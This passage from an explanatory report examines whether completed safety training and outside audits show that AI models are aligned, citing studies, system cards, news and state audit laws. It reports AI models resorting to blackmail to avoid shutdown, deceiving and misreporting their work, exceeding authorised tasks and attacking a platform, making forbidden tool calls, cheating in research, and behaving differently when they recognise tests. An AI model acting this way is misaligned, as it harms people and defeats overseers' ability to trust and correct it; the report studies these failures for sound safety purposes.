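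Monitoring works only for failures that somebody notices and reports. A crash is obvious, but a driver can't see nitrogen oxide, and a copied login token may leave no sign. Somebody has to look for such failures, as the researchers in West Virginia did with the cars and Roche did with the chips.

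## What does completed safety training show about an AI model?

Companies that build AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude train each one before release to refuse harmful requests and follow the developer's rules. A record of this safety training is process evidence, whereas the claim that a model is aligned, meaning that it behaves as intended even in situations nobody tested, is about the product. Whether the record supports the claim depends on how the training changed the model, which researchers have begun to measure.

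### How safety training works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text, after which it can continue a ransom note about as well as a recipe. Developers then train it further to answer questions usefully and decline to do harm. Their methods differ, but most combine example answers, preferences between answers, and written rules.

People, or another AI model, write good example responses to thousands of requests. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make it more likely to respond in the same way. If someone asks how to poison a neighbour's dog, the example response might be a refusal with suggestions for dealing with the barking.

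To train on preferences, people or an AI model compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. The developer uses these choices to build a second model, called a preference model, which gives any answer a score. In the usual version, the gap between two scores sets the probability that a judge would prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B))).

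When two answers have equal scores, the preference model predicts a 50% chance that a judge would prefer either one. A two-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 88%. The main model then writes many answers, the preference model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more common. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), teaches the main model to produce whatever the preference model scores highly, which may differ from what the judges would have chosen.

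Written rules are set out in a document that describes how the model should behave. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its document a constitution. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which Claude drafts a response, compares it with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrites it to fit. The rewritten response then serves as an example answer.

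When safety training ends, the developer knows which examples it used, how long the training ran and how far the model's scores rose on the training material. None of this shows what the model learned that raised its scores. A model that refuses every training request about poisoning a dog may have learned not to help people poison animals, or it may have learned to refuse any message containing the word "poison". Both versions would score the same on those requests, but the second would also refuse an owner who asked what to do about a dog that had eaten rat poison.

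Two models can have identical records of completed safety training but have learned different lessons from it. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI's researchers trained two models with the same design, the same amount of safety training and the same other data. One learned mainly to refuse harmful requests, and the other learned to give the most helpful answer it safely could.

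### What developers claim

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". In the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the company credited years of research on training and alignment, but it also cited an evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it was allowed to do. OpenAI had built the evaluation after its own agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a security exercise earlier that summer. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that OpenAI adds for customers, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

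Other statements rely more on the training. Before the launch, OpenAI said its stronger safeguards included training the model to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably and to respect safety restrictions. In its safety overview, OpenAI called alignment the "primary lever" for preventing misbehaviour and described monitoring as an additional layer. These are fair descriptions of what the company did, and it published test results alongside them. But knowing only that OpenAI trained the model to respect restrictions doesn't show a reader how reliably the model respects them.

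Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests, OpenAI added an explanation of which tests it had built after training. It also warned that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

The concern that most resembles box-ticking is that a model might pretend to behave well to pass its alignment tests. The AI news publication Transformer reported that GPT-6 Astra was remarkably aware of being evaluated, which raised this concern about its results on OpenAI's tests.

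### Why completion sorts nothing

Unlike the MOT, safety training has no point at which a bad model fails. It ends when the developer has run the planned steps or decides that further training isn't worth the cost, and engineers can restart a run that crashes. An aligned model and a misaligned one are about equally likely to reach the end, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is close to 1 and finishing is little evidence of alignment. A developer may abandon a model that turns out badly, but it learns that by testing the model, so the evidence comes from the tests.

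Completed safety training is evidence that a model is safe only to the extent that such training improves models, and the strength of that evidence depends on the kind of misbehaviour. Concluding that the model is safe also requires that the developer actually ran the training, that the training was enough to produce the intended behaviour, that it covered the situations that matter, and that the behaviour lasts in real use.

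### From chatbots to agents

In 2025 Anthropic published tests of AI models working as agents, which use software tools such as email to carry out tasks on their own. The tests used fictional scenarios that tempted the models to misbehave. In the best-known scenario, an agent learned that an engineer was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time.

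The great majority of the safety training Anthropic gave its Claude 4 models consisted of chat conversations in which the model had no tools. Kutasov and colleagues write that this had been enough for models that people mostly used for chatting, but it was not enough for agents.

Kutasov and colleagues also considered whether the safety training had accidentally rewarded the behaviour, or whether training meant to make the model more capable had produced it as a side effect. To check, they ran a scaled-down version of their training on a smaller model. The misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off, which suggests that the training was failing to remove a tendency the model already had. Claude also misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name. They concluded that, in situations the safety training didn't cover, the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary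 text, including science fiction about dangerous machines.

They then tried several ways to close the gap in Claude Sonnet 4. They measured the average rate of misbehaviour in three scenarios, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime.

| Extra training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI declining a very similar temptation | 15% |
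| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | About 3% |
| About three times as much of the same material | About 1% |
| A much smaller set of examples in which the AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | About 1% |

The 15% result came from training on 10,000 examples, each showing the right behaviour in a situation much like the test. This training removed less than a third of the misbehaviour, although it would look thorough on paper. The content of the examples mattered more than their number. When the researchers prepared the advice examples without the final step, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

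Training on examples that resembled the test lowered the rate of misbehaviour in the test but did not improve results on a broader set of audits that the team had kept separate. Kutasov and colleagues warned that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios of this kind, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

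This kind of training is like a company making repairs just before an audit. If a developer trains every model on the test, a misaligned model becomes almost as likely to pass as an aligned one. The advice examples avoided this problem because they looked nothing like the test. In them, the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. Improvement on the test was therefore better evidence that the model had learned something general. The model also did better on an older version of the broader audits.

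Anthropic says its models since Claude Haiku 4.5 have never resorted to blackmail in the test. Kutasov and colleagues say the 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 is a result on their current tests and "not a guarantee of safety across all possible situations". Anthropic tested its own models with its own scenarios, but many of the results reflect badly on its earlier training, which makes them easier to believe.

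### Refusing in words and acting with tools

A model that refuses a harmful request in conversation may still carry it out when it has the tools to do so. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu (2026) gave two models 1,500 scenarios involving financial transactions. Both models followed the rules in every scenario when they could only write text, but broke the same rules in up to 85% of cases when they had tools to carry out the transactions.

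Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six leading models of the time, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, with simulated tools in fields such as medicine, law and finance. They counted the runs in which a model refused in its written answer but also made a forbidden tool call. One model told the user it had to follow data-protection rules while it was retrieving patients' records.

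The researchers found 219 such runs even when the instructions told the models to check that each action was authorised. About 4,500 runs combined those instructions with a harmful request, so the rate was probably about one in 20. The count leaves out runs in which a model used the tool and didn't refuse at all. But the researchers scored the model's final message, so in some cases a model may have opened the records and then declined to reveal them, which still breaks the rules but does less harm.

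Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five openly available models 384 harmful requests, each once as an ordinary chat message and once with tools available. They then measured how often each model made an unsafe tool call for the requests it had refused in chat.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Of those, unsafe call with tools | With added safety instructions |
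|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 4% |

Qwen3-14B had one of the best refusal rates in chat and the worst record with tools. Command R's low figure is less reassuring than it looks, because it used a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The requests with tools named particular tools and the chat versions did not, which may explain some of the difference between the chat and tool results.

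Gupta and colleagues also compared the internal activity that harmful and harmless chat requests produced in the models, and used the average difference to measure the tendency to refuse. In four of the five models this signal was weaker when tools were available, and in all five a weaker signal was associated with more unsafe tool calls. Restoring the signal to its level in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly because the model then made no tool call. Training seems to have given these models a response to harmful requests that only partly controls what they do.

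However, refusal training can carry over to tool use. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), researchers trained models to refuse harmful requests in plain text, with no tool calls in the training. Harmful tool use fell by 20 percentage points in one model, 55 in another and 62 in a third, and all three still made about 95% or more of their harmless calls. The same training gave unclear results in other models, and the researchers ran each experiment only once. A developer would have to test each model to know whether its training had carried over.

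### Training that fixed known faults

The strongest evidence that safety training works on specific faults comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The paper covers ten faults, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). For each fault, AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 invented training methods and tried them on small open models with about two to seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

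The agents could see their scores on three to five safety tests for each fault, but not the test questions. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement each method achieved:

share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before).

A model that went from 60% to 80% would have closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of the results, so a method that left any one test unimproved scored zero. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

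The best-scoring method for each of the ten faults also improved the model on a safety test that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. In nearly every case, the trained models also did better in Petri, an automated audit that tries to provoke misbehaviour over several turns of conversation. When the agents optimised for only one test, the improvement didn't generalise, which fits Anthropic's experience with training on scenarios close to its own test.

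These results support the claim that training can improve a model, but only for faults that somebody has already identified and can measure. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains would survive extensive later training on other tasks. They also had to check whether the agents had followed the rules, and found that 39 of 1,601 methods involved cheating, most often by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. The reported results include none of these 39 methods.

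In a separate trial, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours, it had found 2,400 examples that brought the model to 65% on an audit of all ten faults. The released Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72% after the full training. The audit tries to provoke misbehaviour, so these scores don't measure how often the model misbehaves in ordinary conversations. The much shorter training came within seven points of the full training, so the amount of training was a poor guide to the audit score. The comparison favours the agent, because it could optimise for the audit, while Anthropic's training has many other aims.

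Faults that nobody has a test for are harder to catch. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how AI systems doing alignment research could produce convincing work with errors that neither they nor their human supervisors notice. The developer would then be confident that it had aligned its next model when it had not, much as the people who approved the Nimrod's safety case were confident in an unsafe aircraft.

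### When the model recognises the test

Tests made after training are product evidence, but they can mislead if the model knows it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that this can distort results in either direction. A model may behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it recognises a simulation in which its actions have no consequences. The latter may have happened in the blackmail scenario, since Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated it as the opening of a dramatic story. If so, the 96% overstates how likely the model would be to blackmail someone in a real office.

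Most of the concern is about the first possibility. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found that models refused more often in runs where they remarked that they were being evaluated, but this alone doesn't show that recognising the test caused the refusals. A 2025 experiment by Schoen and colleagues, cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), is better evidence of a cause. When they added remarks about being tested to a model's written reasoning, or removed them, the rate of covert actions changed.

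The same source reports figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. When asked after an interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.5 detected tests 12.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. Yet the rate of unprompted remarks about being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3% between the two versions. A developer who watched only for such remarks would have concluded that the model's awareness of tests was falling.

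A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 10% of situations that it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. Then

measured misbehaviour = 10% × (1 − share of tests recognised).

The developer measures a failure rate of 8.75% if the model recognises 12.5% of tests, but only 5.45% if it recognises 45.5%. The measured rate falls by more than a third although the model's behaviour in use hasn't changed. If the model recognised every test, the measured rate would be zero. This is the worst case, because real models don't always behave better when they recognise a test, and a model that can identify a test when asked may not have noticed it at the time.

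The effect also varies between models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 open models and concludes that safety claims from benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness was measured.

Volkswagen's cars also behaved differently during emissions tests, but its engineers wrote software to make them do so. An AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, so a developer acting in good faith may not know that the test results are unreliable.

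### The model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October for ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests GPT-6.1 Astra did not accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking first. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes relied on outside tools when this was unsafe.

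Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and describing its work. It had improved on what the company calls laziness, or giving up on difficult tasks. Jain described a trade-off between safety and other qualities. A model that persists with hard tasks may also be more likely to continue when it should stop and ask.

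Completing the training process was not enough for OpenAI to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it tested and rejected. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, the company plans to keep the underlying model and train it further. The rejection shows that a model can fail these tests, which makes a pass more informative, but it doesn't show how many unsafe models would pass.

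Outsiders know about the test results mainly from what OpenAI told one newspaper. The company was under unusual pressure. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Florida's attorney general was suing it, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. This pressure may have made OpenAI stricter, in which case a later model with similar faults might get through.

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the company's summary, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short on honest reporting, among other things. GPT-6.2 may still have been considerably better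 at it than GPT-6.1, but without a published pass mark, outsiders can't tell whether the model improved enough or OpenAI tolerated more of the problem.

OpenAI also found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The blogger argued that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground, because its tests are becoming less reliable. The calculation above shows how that could happen, but nobody has published how GPT-6.2 Astra behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, so we don't know whether it did.

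### Where the comparison with audits fails

Safety training changes a model, whereas an audit changes a company only if somebody acts on the findings. Experiments by Anthropic and by Chen and colleagues show that safety training can greatly reduce particular kinds of misbehaviour, so a model that has completed it is probably safer than the same model without it. A certificate doesn't always support the equivalent claim about the company that holds it.

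Completed safety training is in one respect weaker evidence than a certificate, because no agreed standard sets out what the training must contain or when it is complete. Anyone who doubted Target's certificate could at least read PCI DSS and find the gaps in it. Anthropic trains its models to follow its own constitution, and other developers write their own rules. A statement that a model has completed safety training therefore means that its developer did what it had planned, and the plan may or may not have been thorough.

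Developers also report much more than the completion of safety training. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra covers tests of whether the model obeys restrictions, deceives users and misbehaves in realistic work, along with evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. In a simulation on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal programming tasks, the model received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulated conditions were close to ordinary use, and this is the kind of evidence the safety engineers wanted for aircraft software. People who repeat that a model is "safety-trained" are more open to the charge of mistaking a procedure for safety than developers who publish such results.

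Even good evidence from testing a model can mislead a reader who sees only some of the tests. In OpenAI's evaluation after the Hugging Face attack, GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so almost half the time. But Mint reported that the UK AI Security Institute found, in simulations, that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out an unauthorised supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. The two findings are compatible because the scenarios differed, but a customer who saw only one could easily choose the wrong model for the job.

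## Will audits of AI developers repeat the pattern?

An outsider who sees only the tests a developer chooses to publish can't tell what a fuller examination would have found. During 2026 two American states passed laws on outside audits of AI, six technology companies promised the White House to hire auditors, and Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Most of these checks had not begun by December, so for now their rules are the best guide to them.

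### The new checks

Illinois enacted the most demanding American rules in July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps somebody make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. From 2028, each must also hire an independent auditor every year to check that it has met these requirements and followed its own framework. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California and New York have similar laws but don't require the audit.

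California passed two further laws in September. Under *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), a state agency will set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney) presents the law as a framework for independent safety assessments, but the law doesn't require any developer to undergo one. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of the internal controls that developers need to comply with state law.

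The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September, is one page long and has no legal force. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, President Trump called it "morally binding". Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the results. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that in December the companies agreed to hire the external auditor by the end of the year and to adopt minimum standards for their internal controls by the end of January 2027. The auditor may therefore start work before there are standards to audit against.

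Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already committed his company to embedded outside evaluators that September, and OpenAI promised to do the same. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes OpenAI's first agreements, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which all test or analyse AI models. OpenAI linked this work to its commitments under the accord.

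The European Union's AI Act requires a "conformity assessment" before a company can sell a high-risk AI system, such as one that ranks job applicants. The maker usually does this itself, by checking its quality system and technical documents and signing a declaration. A notified body, the type of organisation that certified PIP's breast implants, is required mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already needed one, such as many medical devices. Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, don't need a conformity assessment, but the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it.

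| Check | Who chooses the auditor | What the auditor examines | If the developer fails | Legal effect of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, from 2028 | The developer | Compliance with the Act, and internal controls | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | No relief from other laws |
| California's SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an audit | Internal controls and processes | No penalty under this law | Courts can take the audit into account |
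| White House accord | The company | Whether its controls and monitoring work | No legal penalty | None |
| Evaluators at OpenAI | OpenAI | Models, data, monitoring and OpenAI's own tests | No legal penalty | None |
| EU, where a notified body takes part | The maker | Quality system and documents, with tests if needed | The maker can't sell the system | The maker can sell it |

### Who chooses and pays

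Developers choose their own auditors in every row of the table. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord provides for no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The signatories plan to meet and agree on standards themselves, so the companies under audit will also write the rules, whereas the card networks wrote PCI DSS for other companies to follow.

Illinois and California let developers pay their auditors but ban fees that depend on the result. Illinois also bars developers and auditors from having a financial interest in each other. These rules prevent an obvious form of corruption, but a developer can still replace a strict auditor with a lenient one the following year. The Gujarat experiment took that choice away from polluting plants.

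California's register deals with some other conflicts of interest. An auditor may not evaluate a system or control that it designed, or assign to the audit anyone who held a relevant job at the developer in the previous 12 months. No one may seek a job with the developer while working on its audit. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit, but the enacted law lets them apply the day after they sign the report. This is a serious gap because the developers under audit are also among the most attractive employers in the field.

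Licensed accountants don't have to follow California's independence rules if they comply with their own profession's rules. That is reasonable in principle, because the profession's rules are long-established and detailed. But if the accusations about Delve are true, those rules did not stop accounting firms from signing reports they had not checked.

A public register would make it easier for a state to assign auditors at random, as the researchers in Gujarat did, and to pay them from a common fund. Neither state has chosen to do this. Random assignment would be harder for AI than for factory emissions, because few people can assess a frontier model and developers would worry about showing trade secrets to an auditor they didn't choose. But even with only three or four qualified firms, a state could pick each developer's auditor at random, and no firm would then depend on pleasing one client.

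### Does the audit reach the model?

The Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a developer did what it said it would do. If a developer sets a very high threshold for treating a model as dangerous and its models never reach it, the developer has followed its framework, and the Act does not require the auditor to say whether the threshold was sensible. A developer's own plan can be too weak, just as the encryption rules in PCI DSS were too weak to protect Hannaford's customers.

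The Act does push developers towards product evidence in other ways. They must explain in the framework how they use outside parties to assess catastrophic risks and test their safeguards. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, the results and how far outsiders were involved. An auditor can check that these assessments took place and that the summary is honest. The Act also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer could be penalised separately for a misleading framework.

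The auditor's access is less certain. The developer must provide "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever it has published, but it can make the auditor read them on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions make sense for documents that a thief or a foreign government might want, but they also make the auditor's work harder to check later. The Act doesn't state whether the auditor can run the model, so an auditor who wants to may have to persuade the developer that it is necessary.

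California's register covers audits of internal controls, processes or systems, so a laboratory that only tests how models behave may not need to register. SB 813 goes a little further. It requires the agency to consider whether an organisation can assess the risks of a system in operation, and it requires applicants to list the benchmarks and methods they propose to use.

The most useful requirement in AB 1405 is that the audit report describe anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in the evidence or access. A customer who read such a report would know much more than one who saw Target's certificate. But the law only requires the auditor to give the report to the developer. Illinois requires developers to publish their audit reports, with redactions, within 30 days, but doesn't specifically require the auditor to list gaps in access. A law that combined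 both requirements would serve customers better.

OpenAI's evaluators should have the closest access to the model. Depending on the evaluation, they will be able to use versions of the model saved during training, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and to speak to the staff responsible. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Transluce will look for problems that OpenAI's own alignment tests miss. Goodfire will analyse models during training and plans to publish its findings, but its work will be closer to consulting than to auditing because it is mainly meant to help OpenAI's researchers.

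This is the direct evidence safety engineers ask for. It is also the check a developer can most easily stop, because no law requires OpenAI to invite the evaluators back.

### Surprise visits

Neither Illinois nor California requires auditors to arrive unannounced. After the PIP scandal, European lawmakers passed a 2017 regulation that requires notified bodies to visit medical device manufacturers without warning at least once every five years and test samples of their devices. The AI Act's procedure for notified bodies provides for periodic audits but doesn't require them to be unannounced.

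An unannounced visit to an AI developer could still be useful. The auditor might check whether the monitoring described in the framework was switched on for the models staff were using that day, or ask an engineer to show how an alert would reach someone with the authority to act.

An unannounced audit doesn't help if the model can tell it is being tested. Records of ordinary use are more informative, because the model produced them while doing real work. OpenAI has agreed to give Apollo Research records of the behaviour its systems flagged and of its interventions. If those records cover ordinary internal use, they will resemble the road tests that exposed Volkswagen. But they will include only behaviour that OpenAI's monitoring noticed, so Apollo would also need to check a sample of unflagged activity.

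### After a failure, and after a pass

Illinois can fine a developer for not hiring an auditor, for publishing false statements or for breaking its own framework. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that the audit rule covers and a much smaller share for the largest developers. Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties, and nobody has the power under the Act to stop a release. Developers have to publish the audit report, so bad publicity may matter more to them than the fine. In the EU, a maker whose system fails a required assessment can't lawfully sell it there.

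An early version of SB 813 would have given developers a strong reason to seek a certificate. If an approved private body had certified a model at the time of an injury, a court would have presumed that the model's developer had taken reasonable care (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). An injured person could still have won, but only by overcoming that presumption.

Such a rule might have persuaded more developers to accept outside checks, but it would also have written the mistaken inference into law by treating a certificate as evidence of care before anyone had examined the certifier's work. Developers would have had a financial reason to look for the certifier whose approval was easiest to get.

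The enacted law treats an audit as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. That seems about right, because a judge or jury can ask what the auditor examined and weigh the audit accordingly. The Illinois Act similarly doesn't release developers from their duties under other laws. ITPro reports that California is suing OpenAI over what its attorney general describes as 80 incidents showing a loss of control. In a similar future case, a developer could present its audits as evidence, and the state could point out what those audits didn't cover.

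### New York's audits of hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a similar mandate, Local Law 144, which bars employers from using certain automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has checked the tools for race and sex bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor's main measure is the impact ratio:

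impact ratio = share of a group that the tool selects ÷ share of the most-selected group.

If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a rough warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer could post a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

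For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the documents the law requires. Only 18 had posted an audit, and 13 had posted the notice to candidates.

Wright and colleagues did not call these figures mass disobedience, because the law leaves employers to judge whether their tool plays a large enough part in decisions for the rules to apply. An employer that posts nothing may be breaking the law, may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the rules, and outsiders cannot tell which. The researchers called this "null compliance".

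Nearly all the audits that employers posted reported ratios above 0.8. Most of the tools may have been fair by this measure. But an employer with a bad result has good reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to it or to stop using the tool, and in either case it never publishes the audit. Wright and colleagues thought employers' discretion might explain the pattern. The published audits may therefore be weak evidence about the tools whose audits employers didn't publish.

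Illinois has avoided part of this problem. Its thresholds for revenue and computing power are much harder to dispute than New York's definition. The state will also publish a list of the large developers that have filed a disclosure statement, which they must do from 2027. Since few companies will be on the list, reporters and customers should quickly notice if one of them hasn't published its audit. SB 813 resembles New York's law more closely, because a developer that expects a bad result can choose not to ask for an audit.

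### Can testing become theater?

Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system or try to misuse it to find its weaknesses, can also give false assurance, even though it examines the model itself rather than paperwork. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Michael Feffer and colleagues reviewed industry cases and research literature. They found that activities called red-teaming differed in their purpose, the part of the system tested, the testers' resources and the decisions that followed. They warned that offering red-teaming as an answer to every possible risk "verges on security theater".

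For example, one developer might give five chemists three months with a version of its model without safeguards, and delay the release until it has fixed what they find. Another might invite volunteers to type rude questions into a chatbot for an afternoon. Both could truthfully announce that outsiders had red-teamed their models. Feffer and colleagues recommended that developers report who did the testing, what they had access to and what happened as a result.

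Their warning is about vague claims, not red-teaming itself. A problem that a red team finds is evidence about the model even if the test was badly organised, but when the team finds nothing, readers need to know how hard it looked.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes a way to make that information easier to compare. It defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of their systems and practices, using secure access to non-public information. It sets out four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest covers time-limited audits of particular systems, and the highest would involve continuous checks designed to hold up even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor.

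The levels address several faults in the older schemes. Continuous checking would reduce the problem of out-of-date certificates, and the levels also cover resistance to deception, which TÜV Rheinland's audits of PIP lacked. Illinois's yearly audit would fall well short of the highest level, since it is periodic and the developer can control much of what the auditor takes away. Buyers who could see an audit's level would be less likely to confuse a yearly audit of this kind with a deeper one.

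Grading could also mislead customers, who might read a level as a safety rating for the model, much as people have read software integrity levels as failure rates. The level would describe how thoroughly the auditor looked. A thorough audit can reach an unfavourable conclusion, so developers should have to publish the findings next to the level. Brundage leads a non-profit that promotes AI auditing, so he has a stake in the idea, but the deeper access the paper calls for would make audits harder for developers to pass.

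### Safety cases before training continues

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce a safety case before continuing a frontier training run. A safety case at that stage could prevent harms that a check before release would come too late to prevent. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal security exercise, before any customer could have relied on a certificate for the model involved.

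A safety case would also require more of developers than the Illinois audit does, because a reviewer could challenge the argument for continuing the run even if the developer had followed its framework. Reviewers would know less about the model than at release, because it would still be changing. The case would have to rest on tests of earlier versions, limits on what the model could access, and a plan for stopping the run if those tests gave bad results.

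The proposal's value depends heavily on who can reject the safety case. If the developer's own managers approve it, they will do so while an expensive run is paused and competitors keep working, a position at least as awkward as the Nimrod team's. Embedded evaluators would be well placed to review it because they would already have seen the training data and the monitoring. They would also need the power to delay the run, or at least to publish their objections before it resumed.

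### Is an imperfect audit better than self-assessment?

Supporters of the new audits can accept most of these criticisms and still argue that having no audit is worse. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a significant change from self-reported compliance. Without an audit, a developer writes the framework, decides whether it followed it and chooses what to tell the public. Even an auditor who only reads documents can catch a developer that claimed to have done an assessment but never did. Staff may also keep better records and finish more of their tests if they expect an auditor to ask for them.

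California's random workplace inspections partly support this argument, although employers could not choose their inspectors. Self-assessment also has some value, since OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests, without any law requiring it to.

The main harm of a weak audit is the confidence it creates. People who trust a model more because of an audit may use it for riskier work. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a post that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote before the auditors had started. He wrote that the accord's controls and audits should make people more confident that AI will work as intended.

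A simple calculation shows when that would outweigh the benefit. Suppose that an audit lowers the chance of harm in each risky use by a fraction r, and that risky use grows by a fraction u. Then

harm with the audit ÷ harm without it = (1 − r) × (1 + u).

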